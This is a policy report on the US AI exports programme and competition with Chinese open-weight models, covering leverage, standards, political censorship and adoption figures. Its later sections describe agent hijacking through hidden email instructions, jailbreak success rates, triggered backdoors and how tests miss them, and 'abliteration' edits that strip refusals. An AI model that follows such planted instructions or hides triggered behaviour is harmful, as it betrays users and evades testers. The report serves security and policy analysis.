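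The call drew 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce official David Fogel said this was three times as many as his colleagues had expected, the Indian news agency IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also warned that they were short of staff for the work.

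On 16 November the Commerce Department named a first group of 33 consortia (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). By then the administration had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence". A second round opened on 30 November for "on-demand" consortia, which companies form to pursue a single deal. These need to supply only the layers the deal requires, which makes the programme more useful to a country that wants American chips but has its own applications.

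Inclusion in the programme does not guarantee a company any sales, and some of the sales would have happened anyway. Salesforce, the business-software company that leads one of the 33 consortia, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) urged the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft and not to approve deals that companies would pursue regardless. CNAS (2025) had proposed concentrating public money on "swing markets", countries that matter more to American strategy than to private investors. The call for proposals favours markets where American help could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology. But it sets no limit on the number of packages, and officials can approve one for any market if they judge it in the national interest.

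Money may limit how far the programme reaches into such markets. The order relies on existing agencies, chiefly the Export-Import Bank, which had about $100 billion left to lend in September 2025, and the International Development Finance Corporation, which can invest up to $205 billion. The America First Policy Institute points out that neither sum is specifically for AI. The bank's chairman planned to use its lending capacity for minerals, nuclear energy and gas, and the development corporation had never committed more than $12 billion in a year. The institute wants the president to reserve about $75 billion for the programme. For comparison, the five largest American builders of AI infrastructure planned to spend $660–690 billion in 2026.

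Faster export licences may attract companies more than loans do. IAPS predicted in 2025 that the programme would appeal most to consortia selling to countries where chip exports need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to those countries in November 2026. Chips going to American-owned companies in these five countries are exempt if the companies meet reporting requirements, so the change mostly affects local and other foreign buyers.

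### Leverage and sovereignty

The case for making other countries dependent on American AI also gives their governments good reason to avoid that dependence. Kratsios addressed this concern at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, telling delegates that complete self-sufficiency in AI was unrealistic for any country but that "strategic autonomy" was achievable with American help. He said the United States was not "pursuing vendor-lock-in" and that American companies could build large, independent AI infrastructure for other countries: "They build it; it's yours." Open-source models would let those countries adapt AI to their own languages and cultures while keeping sensitive data within their borders.

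He also announced a National Champions Initiative, which would fit partner countries' own companies into the American stack. The Export-Import Bank, the development corporation, other agencies and a new World Bank fund had started AI programmes to help poorer countries pay for the stack. A Tech Prosperity Corps, part of the Peace Corps, would send technical volunteers to get the systems working.

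US officials have promised Americans something different. Kratsios said in New Delhi that the United States did not want to impose global standards, but the executive order behind the exports programme is meant to get other countries to adopt American "technologies, standards, and governance models", partly to secure "our continued technological dominance". Weeks after the speech, Kratsios said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) that the programme would cement America's position as "the indispensable engine" of secure AI. But America would not be indispensable to a customer that truly owned its infrastructure and could run its model indefinitely.

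A closed service gives Washington leverage because an American company can cut off access to it. Open weights appeal to foreign governments because they remove that risk. The central difficulty in the security argument is that any guarantee making an American model safer for a foreign ministry to rely on also takes away some of Washington's power over that ministry.

Threats also make customers more likely to leave. Suppose the welfare ministry believes that each month there is a chance p that Washington will cut off its model, which would cost the ministry an amount L. Moving to an open model on its own computers then saves it S + pL a month, and the move pays for itself in C/(S + pL) months. If p is 1 per cent and L is $10 million, pL is $100,000 a month, and the ministry recovers its $3 million in 20 months instead of 60. The calculation leaves out the risks of the open model, but it shows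 why the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models could push away even customers who had lost nothing, since they learned that p was not zero. Leverage over model access therefore works best on customers who have not considered the risk of a cutoff or who have no alternative.

Advocates can reply that the United States does not need the power to cut off a model, because it benefits in other ways, such as goodwill. A country that has built useful public services on free American models may be readier to cooperate on defence or trade. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, and other American policies can easily outweigh it. Chatham House thought that Washington's withdrawal from international institutions and its hostility to foreign students would make an AI alliance harder to build. According to Just Security, India, where Kratsios made his offer, is hedging against heavy reliance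 on American technology because Washington has moved away from rules-based export policy.

A stronger reply is that Washington can give models away and keep its leverage in chips and cloud services. Open weights are useless without computers to run them, and American companies design most of the best AI chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement to export chips worth tens of billions of dollars. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended using chips as leverage for deals with geopolitical swing states. Under the November 2026 chip rule, countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter licensing.

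Leverage over chips has limits, however. Washington can refuse to license the next shipment, but the chips a country already has will keep working, much as downloaded weights do. They will also run Chinese models. The America First Policy Institute suggests that the government could require infrastructure built with the programme's support to run American models, and check this with cryptographic proofs from the chips. That would keep Chinese models off the infrastructure, but few governments would then believe that it was theirs. Selling chips also does little to justify publishing model weights, since Qatar would need chips whichever model it ran.

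The last reply is that keeping Chinese suppliers out is enough by itself. It does not matter whether a ministry pays for its American model, feels grateful for it or fears losing it, so long as it is not building its systems on a Chinese one. This argument suits open weights best because it does not depend on being able to withdraw them. But a ministry that uses a free American model for one task can run Qwen for another on the same computers, and replace either when something better appears. A Chinese developer also loses little money when someone declines to download a free model, though it does lose the chance to sell that user paid services later and any influence that comes from having its model in use.

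## How a widely used model sets standards and carries its maker's choices

A widely used model can affect people who never chose it. Advocates of release usually call this influence "setting standards", a phrase that covers three separate claims. A popular open model may establish technical conventions, such as file formats, that other developers follow. A country whose companies lead the market may gain influence in the formal bodies that adopt international standards. And a model may carry its maker's political and security choices into products built on it. The last claim has the most evidence behind it, although it is the loosest use of the word "standard".

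### File formats, software and chips

When a popular open model appears, people write software to run it, and that software can outlast the model. In 2023, for example, the programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp so that people could run Meta's Llama on ordinary computers. The project's file format, GGUF, became a common way to distribute compressed open-weight models. Later developers had good reason to build models that worked with existing tools. The Chinese start-up 01.AI, for instance, gave its Yi models the same architecture as Llama.

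An American model set conventions, but Chinese models benefit from them just as much. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) compared Nvidia's Bolt model with one of Alibaba's Qwen models, both in the form of GGUF files. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it ran the Chinese weights on Nvidia chips and used the same agent software for every model it compared. These conventions make it easier to switch away from an American model, as does the OpenAI request format, which DeepSeek's service accepts.

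Some work does depend on a particular model. Fine-tuning often produces an adapter, a small file of changes to the weights, which is useless with a different base model. A company that builds a product on one base will probably keep it until the next major version. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Cursor, an American coding tool, used Moonshot's Kimi 2.5 as the base for its Composer 2 model. But Cursor's competitors can still use other bases, and Cursor can switch to another for its next model.

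Chip support could have longer-lasting effects. Engineers have to tune software for each combination of model and chip, and chipmakers have the most reason to do this for popular models. In *Red Lines*, a CNAS report on Chinese AI, Remler (2026) argues that if Qwen becomes the default model on phones and other devices, Alibaba will gain influence over chip design. Alibaba could share technical details with the manufacturers it favours and withhold them from others. This power should be greatest before a model comes out, because engineers can study the weights themselves once they are published.

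Remler also notes that GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), is compatible with Huawei's chips. A popular Chinese model could therefore help sell Chinese hardware. It could equally help Nvidia, since CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a later version on Nvidia chips.

### Votes in formal standards bodies

Formal standards come from organizations such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, and ISO and IEC, which publish joint standards for information technology. Each country's standards body has one vote on a joint ISO/IEC standard, however large its industry. Market presence can still help, because successful companies can afford to send engineers to write drafts, and countries that already use a product have a reason to support a standard that matches it.

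Microsoft's Office Open XML, the format behind modern Word and Excel files, shows how wide use can help a product become a standard. It failed its first ISO/IEC ballot in 2007 but passed in 2008, even though the rival OpenDocument format was already an international standard. Microsoft had lobbied hard, but it also had an enormous number of existing users.

It is harder to see how a popular AI model would produce the same result. Many formal AI standards deal with terminology, risk and management, not model design. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets requirements for how an organization manages its AI systems, and a company can meet them with an American model, a Chinese one or both.

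China is trying to influence formal standards directly. Remler reports that China's national guidelines target "at least 20" international standards, and that Beijing has long campaigned to make the United Nations the main venue for AI governance, where it can build coalitions among developing countries. A government can pursue both goals by sending experts and courting other delegations, whether or not its models are popular. The United States can compete in the same way, as the White House's August 2026 technology strategy proposed. Releasing more models might help, but only indirectly.

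### Political content in Chinese models

China's domestic standards also affect foreign users when a company trains one model for customers at home and abroad. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, explains the rules for AI services offered to the Chinese public. Before launch, a provider must submit 2,000 test questions and show that its model responds acceptably to at least 90 per cent of them, either by refusing or by staying within approved limits. The model may wrongly refuse no more than 5 per cent of harmless questions. The provider must also keep a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords.

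Remler writes that developers probably build in official views by filtering the training data and then training the model to prefer some answers over others. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) offers evidence of the second method. The researchers took the version of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had not yet trained to follow instructions and tuned it to match the finished version's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The match carried over to other subjects but broke down on topics sensitive in China. It did not break down this way when they applied the same procedure to Meta's Llama 2, which suggests that Alibaba's later training treated those topics differently.

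In its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, CAISI asked models 190 questions in English and Chinese about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. According to Remler, the questions ranged from the Tiananmen Square massacre to China's invasion of Vietnam in the 1970s. CAISI scored each model by the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that its answers agreed with. It ran the models on its own computers, so the scores reflect the weights and not a filter in DeepSeek's app. American models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 1.4 and 3.6 per cent.

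| Model and release date | CAISI's test | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | September 2025 | 0.9% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, May 2025 | September 2025 | 15.9% | 25.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, August 2025 | September 2025 | 5% | 12% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | December 2025, with more questions | 7% | about 26% |

The V3.1 figures come from *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). They contradict Remler's claim that Chinese models move closer to party ideology with each generation, since V3.1 was newer than R1-0528 but scored less than half as high. The December scores are not directly comparable with the others because CAISI had expanded the test. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic, which matters for the export argument because most foreign customers do not work in Chinese.

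These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and CAISI's published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 do not cover political content. CEIAS tested somewhat newer models in April 2026. It asked models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories, first in English and then in Mandarin. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 mentioned Australia briefly and then praised the leadership of the Communist Party of China.

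On the ten most sensitive topics, Chinese official content displaced much or all of the answer in 24 per cent of English responses and 59 per cent of Mandarin ones. The rates varied widely between models. GLM-5's rate was 8 per cent in English and 62 per cent in Mandarin, while Qwen 3.5's was about 14 per cent in both. Answers about food, geography and most economic subjects were unaffected, except when they concerned Taiwan.

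The results are better evidence of what customers of hosted services see than of what is in the weights. CEIAS queried the models through OpenRouter, which may send requests to hosts that add their own instructions. It asked each question once per language and had Claude, an American model, score the answers.

Models from American developers can also repeat Beijing's positions. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, asked Nvidia's Bolt whether it was true that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China and measured the probability that it would answer "yes". The probability was 0.03 in English, 0.06 in the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan, and 0.91 in the simplified characters used on the mainland. Similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea produced almost no difference between the scripts.

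Training data may explain some of the gap. In 740,000 Chinese web documents, Ko found that text about Taiwan in simplified characters used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as text in traditional characters. Nvidia discloses that some of Bolt's later training data came from Chinese models, although Ko could not tell whether this affected the result. Nvidia had tested for unwanted bias only in English. An American company that wants to offer Asia an alternative to Chinese models will have to check its model for bias in the languages its customers use.

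### How much survives in other products

The political content of a Chinese model can reach people through an American company. Remler cites research showing that DeepSeek V3 still followed Chinese censorship on Taiwan and Tiananmen when customers used it through Microsoft's Azure cloud. The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee warn that even a renamed product carries the original model's behaviour. How much of that behaviour remains depends on how developers modify the model.

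Removing a model's refusals can leave its political slant in place. Ko tested a Qwen model before and after "abliteration", an edit to the weights that suppresses the internal signal behind refusals. The original refused 23 of the 27 times Ko asked about the events of 1989. The edited version never refused, but it still gave the statement that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic a "yes" probability of at least 0.77 in English and both Chinese scripts. Ko used heavily compressed copies, so results for the full-size versions might differ somewhat.

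Four sentences of instructions had a much greater effect. Ko told the edited Qwen that it was assisting a user in Taiwan, that Taiwan was a sovereign state outside Beijing's jurisdiction, and that it should not present Beijing's claims as fact. On a scale from −1 for Beijing's position to +1 for Taiwan's, its score rose to between 0.93 and 0.97 across the two scripts and English. The instructions supplied the answers to many of the questions, so the test measured instruction-following more than knowledge. The result still shows that a company can override the model's default on a subject the company has anticipated.

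Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, in *Guided Intelligence*, found the task harder in practice. In its tests, developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove what the Chinese Communist Party calls guidance of public opinion, which shapes answers as well as withholding them. The two findings are compatible because a developer can fairly easily correct a model's position on Taiwan but may not think to check what it writes about protests in Kenya.

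The evidence conflicts on whether censorship passes to distilled models. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research by Naseh and colleagues in which DeepSeek R1's censorship passed to models distilled from it. Albergotti reports that CTGT, a San Francisco company, got the opposite result when it trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The DeepSeek model produced the claim that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while CTGT's model produced the claim that the evidence showed they existed. CTGT used 152 pairs of prompts but only one pair of models, and did not establish why the censorship failed to carry over. It also sells distilled models, though not ones based on Chinese models. A buyer would have to test a particular distilled model to find out whether it had inherited the censorship.

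### Hijacked agents and insecure code

A developer's security choices can matter even in products where politics never comes up. An AI agent that reads a customer's email may open a message in which an attacker has hidden instructions, such as to send the customer's passwords to a stranger. CAISI calls this agent hijacking. A well-trained agent should read the message without following the hidden instructions.

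In September 2025, CAISI compared agents based on three DeepSeek models with agents based on American ones. Even agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents using American frontier models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details in a simulated environment. R1-0528 also answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common technique for getting around refusals, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

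Advocates still quote the figure of 12, but it no longer describes Chinese models in general. In July 2026 CAISI put GLM-5.2 in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, then tried 31 publicly known attacks, none of which succeeded. CAISI also used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models in the test, but not for as long as the closed American ones. The closed models were protected by extra systems that their developers run, which people who download open weights have to supply themselves. So part of the remaining gap comes from comparing open models with closed services, and an American open-weight model could have the same disadvantage.

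A model's political training may also affect the code it writes. CEIAS describes tests by CrowdStrike, an American security company, in which DeepSeek R1 produced insecure code about 19 per cent of the time. Adding a politically sensitive detail, such as saying the code was for use in Tibet, made severe security flaws up to 50 per cent more likely, even though the programming task had nothing to do with politics. This might be deliberate, or it could be an accidental effect of training the model to treat certain subjects as dangerous.

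### Suspected hidden functions and the September 2026 advisory

Researchers have measured all of these behaviours. Officials also fear backdoors, hidden functions that stay inactive until a particular trigger appears. A coding model might write safe software for everyone except one defence contractor. Remler notes that researchers have shown how attackers could make coding assistants insert weaknesses, and that the American standards institute NIST has documented ways to make a model produce malicious output in response to a trigger. But Albergotti reported in July 2026 that nobody had produced solid evidence of such a backdoor in a Chinese model.

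Ordinary testing cannot rule out hidden behavior in a model, because testers may never try the right trigger. Comparing files cannot rule it out either. Ko confirmed that the people who removed Qwen's refusals had changed only the 144 blocks of weights they said they had, but noted that someone could hide other training in the same blocks. A foreign ministry would have the same difficulty proving that American weights had no hidden behavior.

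Remler explains that a 2021 Chinese regulation requires companies to report security flaws to the authorities before disclosing them publicly. Chinese intelligence could therefore learn about an accidental weakness in a popular model before its foreign users do, so the government may not need to plant a backdoor. This danger is more plausible than a planted backdoor, though still only suspected, and it is a good reason not to give any Chinese model access to sensitive systems without independent tests.

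In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation. Officials often mention it alongside these fears, but it is about the copying of American models. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of such copying, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They describe millions of requests since late 2024, many of them sent through resellers that hid who was asking. They say, for example, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The advisory's summary does not allege that the resulting models contain hidden functions.

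If the agencies are right, the leading Chinese models got much of their ability from American ones, so a model may not reflect only its maker's choices. A Chinese company can copy an American model's programming skill and still train its own model to follow the Communist Party's line on Taiwan. The agencies recommend that American companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. That may be a sensible defence, but honest foreign customers who buy access through a reseller might wonder whether they are getting altered answers too.

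### Self-hosting and distrust of Washington

Running a Chinese model on one's own computers removes one serious risk. Services hosted in China send customers' data through Chinese infrastructure, where the state can demand it. Remler also cites a security firm that found code in DeepSeek's web login page linking to the systems of China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company. A ministry that downloads the weights and controls its own network can keep its files on that network.

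Remler replies that self-hosting leaves the political content and the vulnerability to hijacking in place, and that code written for a start-up today may later end up with a defence contractor. This is true, but how much it matters depends on what the model is used for. Slanted answers about Tiananmen pose little risk to a tax office that uses Qwen to sort forms in Portuguese, but political bias is a much greater risk to a foreign ministry that uses DeepSeek to write briefings. According to CEIAS, Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek left out key facts about the country's security and inserted Chinese propaganda.

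Some in China also worry about imported values. Remler recounts that Chinese military commentators warned in 2023 that the political values in Western models' training data could subtly influence users. Other governments may have similar doubts about the Action Plan's call for models "founded on American values". Under the same plan, NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk, and federal agencies were to buy only models free of "top-down ideological bias". Those instructions did not dictate what companies could sell abroad, but they showed foreign buyers that the US government also has views on what models should output.

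The two countries' rules are still very different. No American law requires developers to test a model's political answers and pass before offering it to the public, and CAISI found that Chinese models repeat their government's positions more often. American companies can offer that difference as a reason to choose their models, but they would probably persuade more foreign governments by letting those governments test and change the models than by advertising American values.

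## How widely Chinese open-weight models are used, and why

Chinese models have a clear lead among open-weight models, and advocates of broad release often warn that they are becoming the world's default. But most people who use AI use a closed service run by an American company, and those services have more than a billion users. The percentages cited in Washington mostly leave these people out, so it matters what each one is a percentage of.

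Much of the data comes from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which covers about 1,500 language models. Nathan Lambert, one of its two authors, writes Interconnects and campaigns for more American open models. Two other widely quoted statistics appear in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), an essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The House committees that investigated Chinese models in 2026 used another statistic, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

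| Chinese share | Of what | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | Hugging Face downloads of the tracked language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | Lambert and Brand |
| 41% | Downloads from the leading open-model site in the year before the House report | House committees |
| 70% | New adapted models that people published on Hugging Face in February 2026 | Lambert and Brand |
| 73% | Text processed by the ten most-used open models on OpenRouter in January 2026 | Lambert and Brand |
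| Up to 30% | "All AI usage" in some weeks of 2025 | Ramaswamy and Perault |
| 80% | Developers who build with open-source tools | Ramaswamy and Perault |

### Downloads from Hugging Face

Hugging Face counts a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files. An automated test that fetches a small model after every code change can therefore add hundreds of downloads, while a bank that downloads a model once and uses it to answer a million customers adds only one. The count also excludes people who use other sites, such as ModelScope, and cloud customers whose providers may keep their own copies of popular models.

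Counting downloads favours small models, which are cheap to run and convenient for testing. Lambert and Brand found that about three-quarters of downloads were of models with fewer than ten billion parameters. By May 2026 one of Alibaba's Qwen models, with two billion parameters, had 207 million downloads, eight times as many as DeepSeek's R1, which had alarmed Washington. The Qwen family accounts for 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads up to March, so the Chinese lead in downloads is largely due to Alibaba's small models.

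American models led in total downloads until late July 2025. In the year to March 2026, the Chinese total grew twelvefold, while the American total grew fourfold to 723 million. These figures put the Chinese share of that year's downloads at about 62 per cent, well above the committees' 41 per cent. The two counts cover different months and probably different models, since Lambert and Brand left out image generators and several other types.

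The totals also don't show how well some American models have done. To compare models fairly, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by the tenth-highest count for models of similar size at the same age. For models of one to five billion parameters, the tenth-highest count a week after release was 24,000. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B had 166,000 downloads by then, so it scored about 7. Six months after release, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20. Nvidia's Nemotron Super scored 11 after two months, while DeepSeek V3.2 never reached 1.

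High scores are easier to get in a size class with few strong competitors, and one Chinese model, GLM-5, also reached 20 for a time. But many developers will use an American open model if it is good, so China's lead may come more from a shortage of good American models than from a preference for Chinese ones.

### Adapted models and OpenRouter traffic

Derivative models, which people make by fine-tuning or otherwise adapting an existing model, take more work than downloads and so are better evidence that someone is building on that model. Lambert and Brand count derivatives on Hugging Face that have more than five downloads and a labelled base model, excluding files that only repackage a model for use on home computers. Chinese models' share of new derivatives rose from 10 per cent in November 2023 to 70 per cent in February 2026, nearly all of it based on Qwen. The U.S.-China Economic and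 Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) puts the number of Qwen derivatives at over 100,000.

A hobbyist's experiment can pass the five-download threshold, while a company that adapts a model for its own product usually keeps the result private. The derivative count therefore reflects use by researchers and enthusiasts much more than use by businesses.

OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many companies' models, comes closer to measuring actual use because it counts tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Lambert and Brand had figures only for each month's ten most-used open models, so their counts may be too low for a company whose traffic is spread over many models. OpenRouter's users also switch models more readily than most customers do.

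Shares on OpenRouter change quickly. The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it had 27 per cent of open-model traffic. Meta's share fell from 37 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August. A country's lead on OpenRouter can depend on one or two recent releases, so it is weak evidence that developers have settled on a default.

The a16z figure of 30 per cent comes from a study the firm conducted with OpenRouter. It is best read as a share of all traffic on OpenRouter, including traffic to closed models. Ramaswamy and Perault call it a share of "all AI usage", but OpenRouter does not see what people type into ChatGPT or Google's Gemini app. The 73 per cent figure is much higher because it leaves out closed models.

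### The 80 per cent claim

Ramaswamy and Perault claim only that "among developers building with open source tools, 80% are using Chinese open source tools," but people often repeat the figure as though it meant that four in five American start-ups run on Chinese AI. Ramaswamy and Perault do not describe a survey or a sample. The number seems to come from Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, who told The Economist in August 2025 that a start-up using open models had about an 80 per cent chance of using a Chinese one. He was estimating from the companies that come to his firm for money.

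The 80 per cent figure excludes developers who use only closed models. If a quarter of start-ups used open models, for example, 80 per cent of that quarter would be one in five of all start-ups. A start-up also counts as "using" a Chinese model whether it builds its whole product on Qwen or uses the model for one minor task, and it may also pay for Claude or ChatGPT.

A survey of a representative sample of companies would be better evidence, but neither a16z nor Lambert and Brand offer one. Even a good survey would miss companies that unknowingly use a Chinese model built into a product they bought from an American supplier.

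A more systematic count exists for governments, though it does not show how many rely on China. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, from the newsletter consensusdrift, describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty are language-model projects, and 40 of those disclose how they build their models. Seventeen start from scratch, 19 adapt an existing open-weight model, and four do both. So over half of the projects that disclose their method use open weights, which gives any developer that publishes good open-weight models a chance to supply them. Singapore's national AI programme, for instance, built a recent model on Qwen.

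### What the House committees found at three companies

The House investigation gives the most detailed account of how American companies use Chinese models. It began after Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, a remark quoted in the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). In April 2026 the Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reported that the committees wanted to know which Chinese models the companies used, why they chose them and what contact they had with the developers.

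In July the committees sent similar questions to the food-delivery company DoorDash. All three companies supplied documents and briefed committee staff. The committees also held closed meetings with federal agencies, AI developers and academics, and published their findings on 20 November.

Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The committees acknowledged that running the models in America greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

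DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families in what it called a "non-trivial" way, which meant spending at least $5,000 on computing for each. That is a low threshold for a company of its size, so the figure measures how many model families its engineers seriously tried, not how much the business depends on them. DoorDash said it could replace most of these models almost immediately, but that one, embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months.

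Those estimates are some of the only direct evidence of how hard it is to switch models. They fit the view that most users can leave a model quickly, except for the few who have integrated it deeply. But a company under investigation for using Chinese models has a reason to say it could drop them easily.

Anysphere built Composer 2, a model for Cursor, on Moonshot's Kimi and sells it under its own name. The public learned of the Chinese base only after an independent developer identified it. Before then, Cursor's customers could not have reported in a survey that they used a Chinese model. Hugging Face's count of derivative models would not have included Composer 2, because Anysphere did not publish the model's weights.

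Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, so China's model developers earned nothing from the two companies' use of their models, and spending figures would not include it. Bot Mutiny's account of the first 20 pages mentions no allegation that any of the companies broke the law.

The committees called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". They picked at least one because it had already said publicly it used Qwen, so the investigation cannot show how common such use is. The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) names the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase as another user.

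### Price, customisation and performance

Airbnb described Qwen as "fast and cheap", according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation Into National Security Risks* (2026). Downloading an open-weight model is free, but the user has to buy or rent computers to run it. This usually costs less than paying the developer of a leading closed model for each request. Ramaswamy and Perault cite economic research which estimated that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by over 70 per cent and saved users $25 billion that year.

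That estimate is for open models in general, so an American open model could offer much of the same saving. Chinese models have an advantage because they combine a low price with good performance. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* estimates that they provide about 90 per cent of an American model's capabilities at a fraction of the cost. A company that uses a model to summarise phone calls or suggest restaurants may never need the other 10 per cent.

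Customisation matters just as much to companies such as Anysphere, which could train Moonshot's weights further on programming tasks and sell the result. Developers of closed models allow some fine-tuning, but on their own terms and computers, and they can change the price or retire the model. American companies want to avoid depending on American AI suppliers for much the same reason that foreign ministries do. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) quotes the two chairmen's July letter to DoorDash, in which they accepted that American companies wanted "alternatives to reliance on a small number of proprietary model providers".

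The committees reported that the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models, in the most recent independent ranking they reviewed. Lambert and Brand found that the best Chinese open models overtook the best American ones in late 2024 on two widely used rankings. The Chinese models' lead in quality was much smaller than their lead in use. Lambert and Brand say that people who can choose any open model tend to choose the best, so a small advantage in performance can produce a large one in adoption. If that is right, a slightly better American model could win back many of these users, though they could switch again if a slightly better Chinese model followed.

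In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, blamed the companies and predicted that they would always "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". Airbnb kept Qwen on American servers, which suggests that it did not ignore those issues altogether. The committees partly blamed the lack of an American alternative and recommended building one.

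### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), published by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, gives five possible reasons why Chinese companies release models they could have sold, and notes that several could be true at once. Its simplest explanation is that Chinese models cost far less to train than American ones, so the companies are giving away less than it seems.

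Publishing a model is also good marketing for a company that foreigners have little reason to trust. Zhipu's main model was closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, a director at the company, said its leaders changed their minds after DeepSeek's R1 showed that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still charge for access to it. He also thought Zhipu had no other way into the American market, where "people just don't accept your API", the paid connection that lets programs use a model on the developer's servers. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, quotes his account.

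Other Chinese companies keep some of their models closed. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, does not publish its Doubao models. Alibaba publishes most of the Qwen family but sold Qwen 3 Max only as a service. Chinese media reported a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who wanted more revenue. This freedom to choose strongly suggests that Beijing is not ordering companies to publish.

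### Beijing's reasons for supporting them

Cheung and Wang nonetheless see a national strategy, which they attribute mainly to China's shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent as much computing power as the United States, which put it two years behind. In 2025 the four biggest American technology firms invested at least $350 billion in AI, compared with less than $40 billion by their Chinese equivalents. Publishing weights lets developers worldwide improve Chinese models at their own expense. It also lets them run the models on their own chips, so a company can reach users it doesn't have enough chips to serve.

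Open weights also help China's chipmakers, because their engineers can tune chips and software directly to a popular model. The chipmakers need the help, since by Liang's account it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

Chinese agencies also want models that nobody abroad can switch off. A ministry, bank or army unit that has the weights can run a model offline and train it on classified data. IANS reports that a July 2026 tender for a military cyber training centre required DeepSeek, and that another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. This gives Beijing a good reason to want the weights inside China, but it doesn't explain why Beijing lets developers publish them to the world, since developers could share them privately with Chinese agencies and chipmakers.

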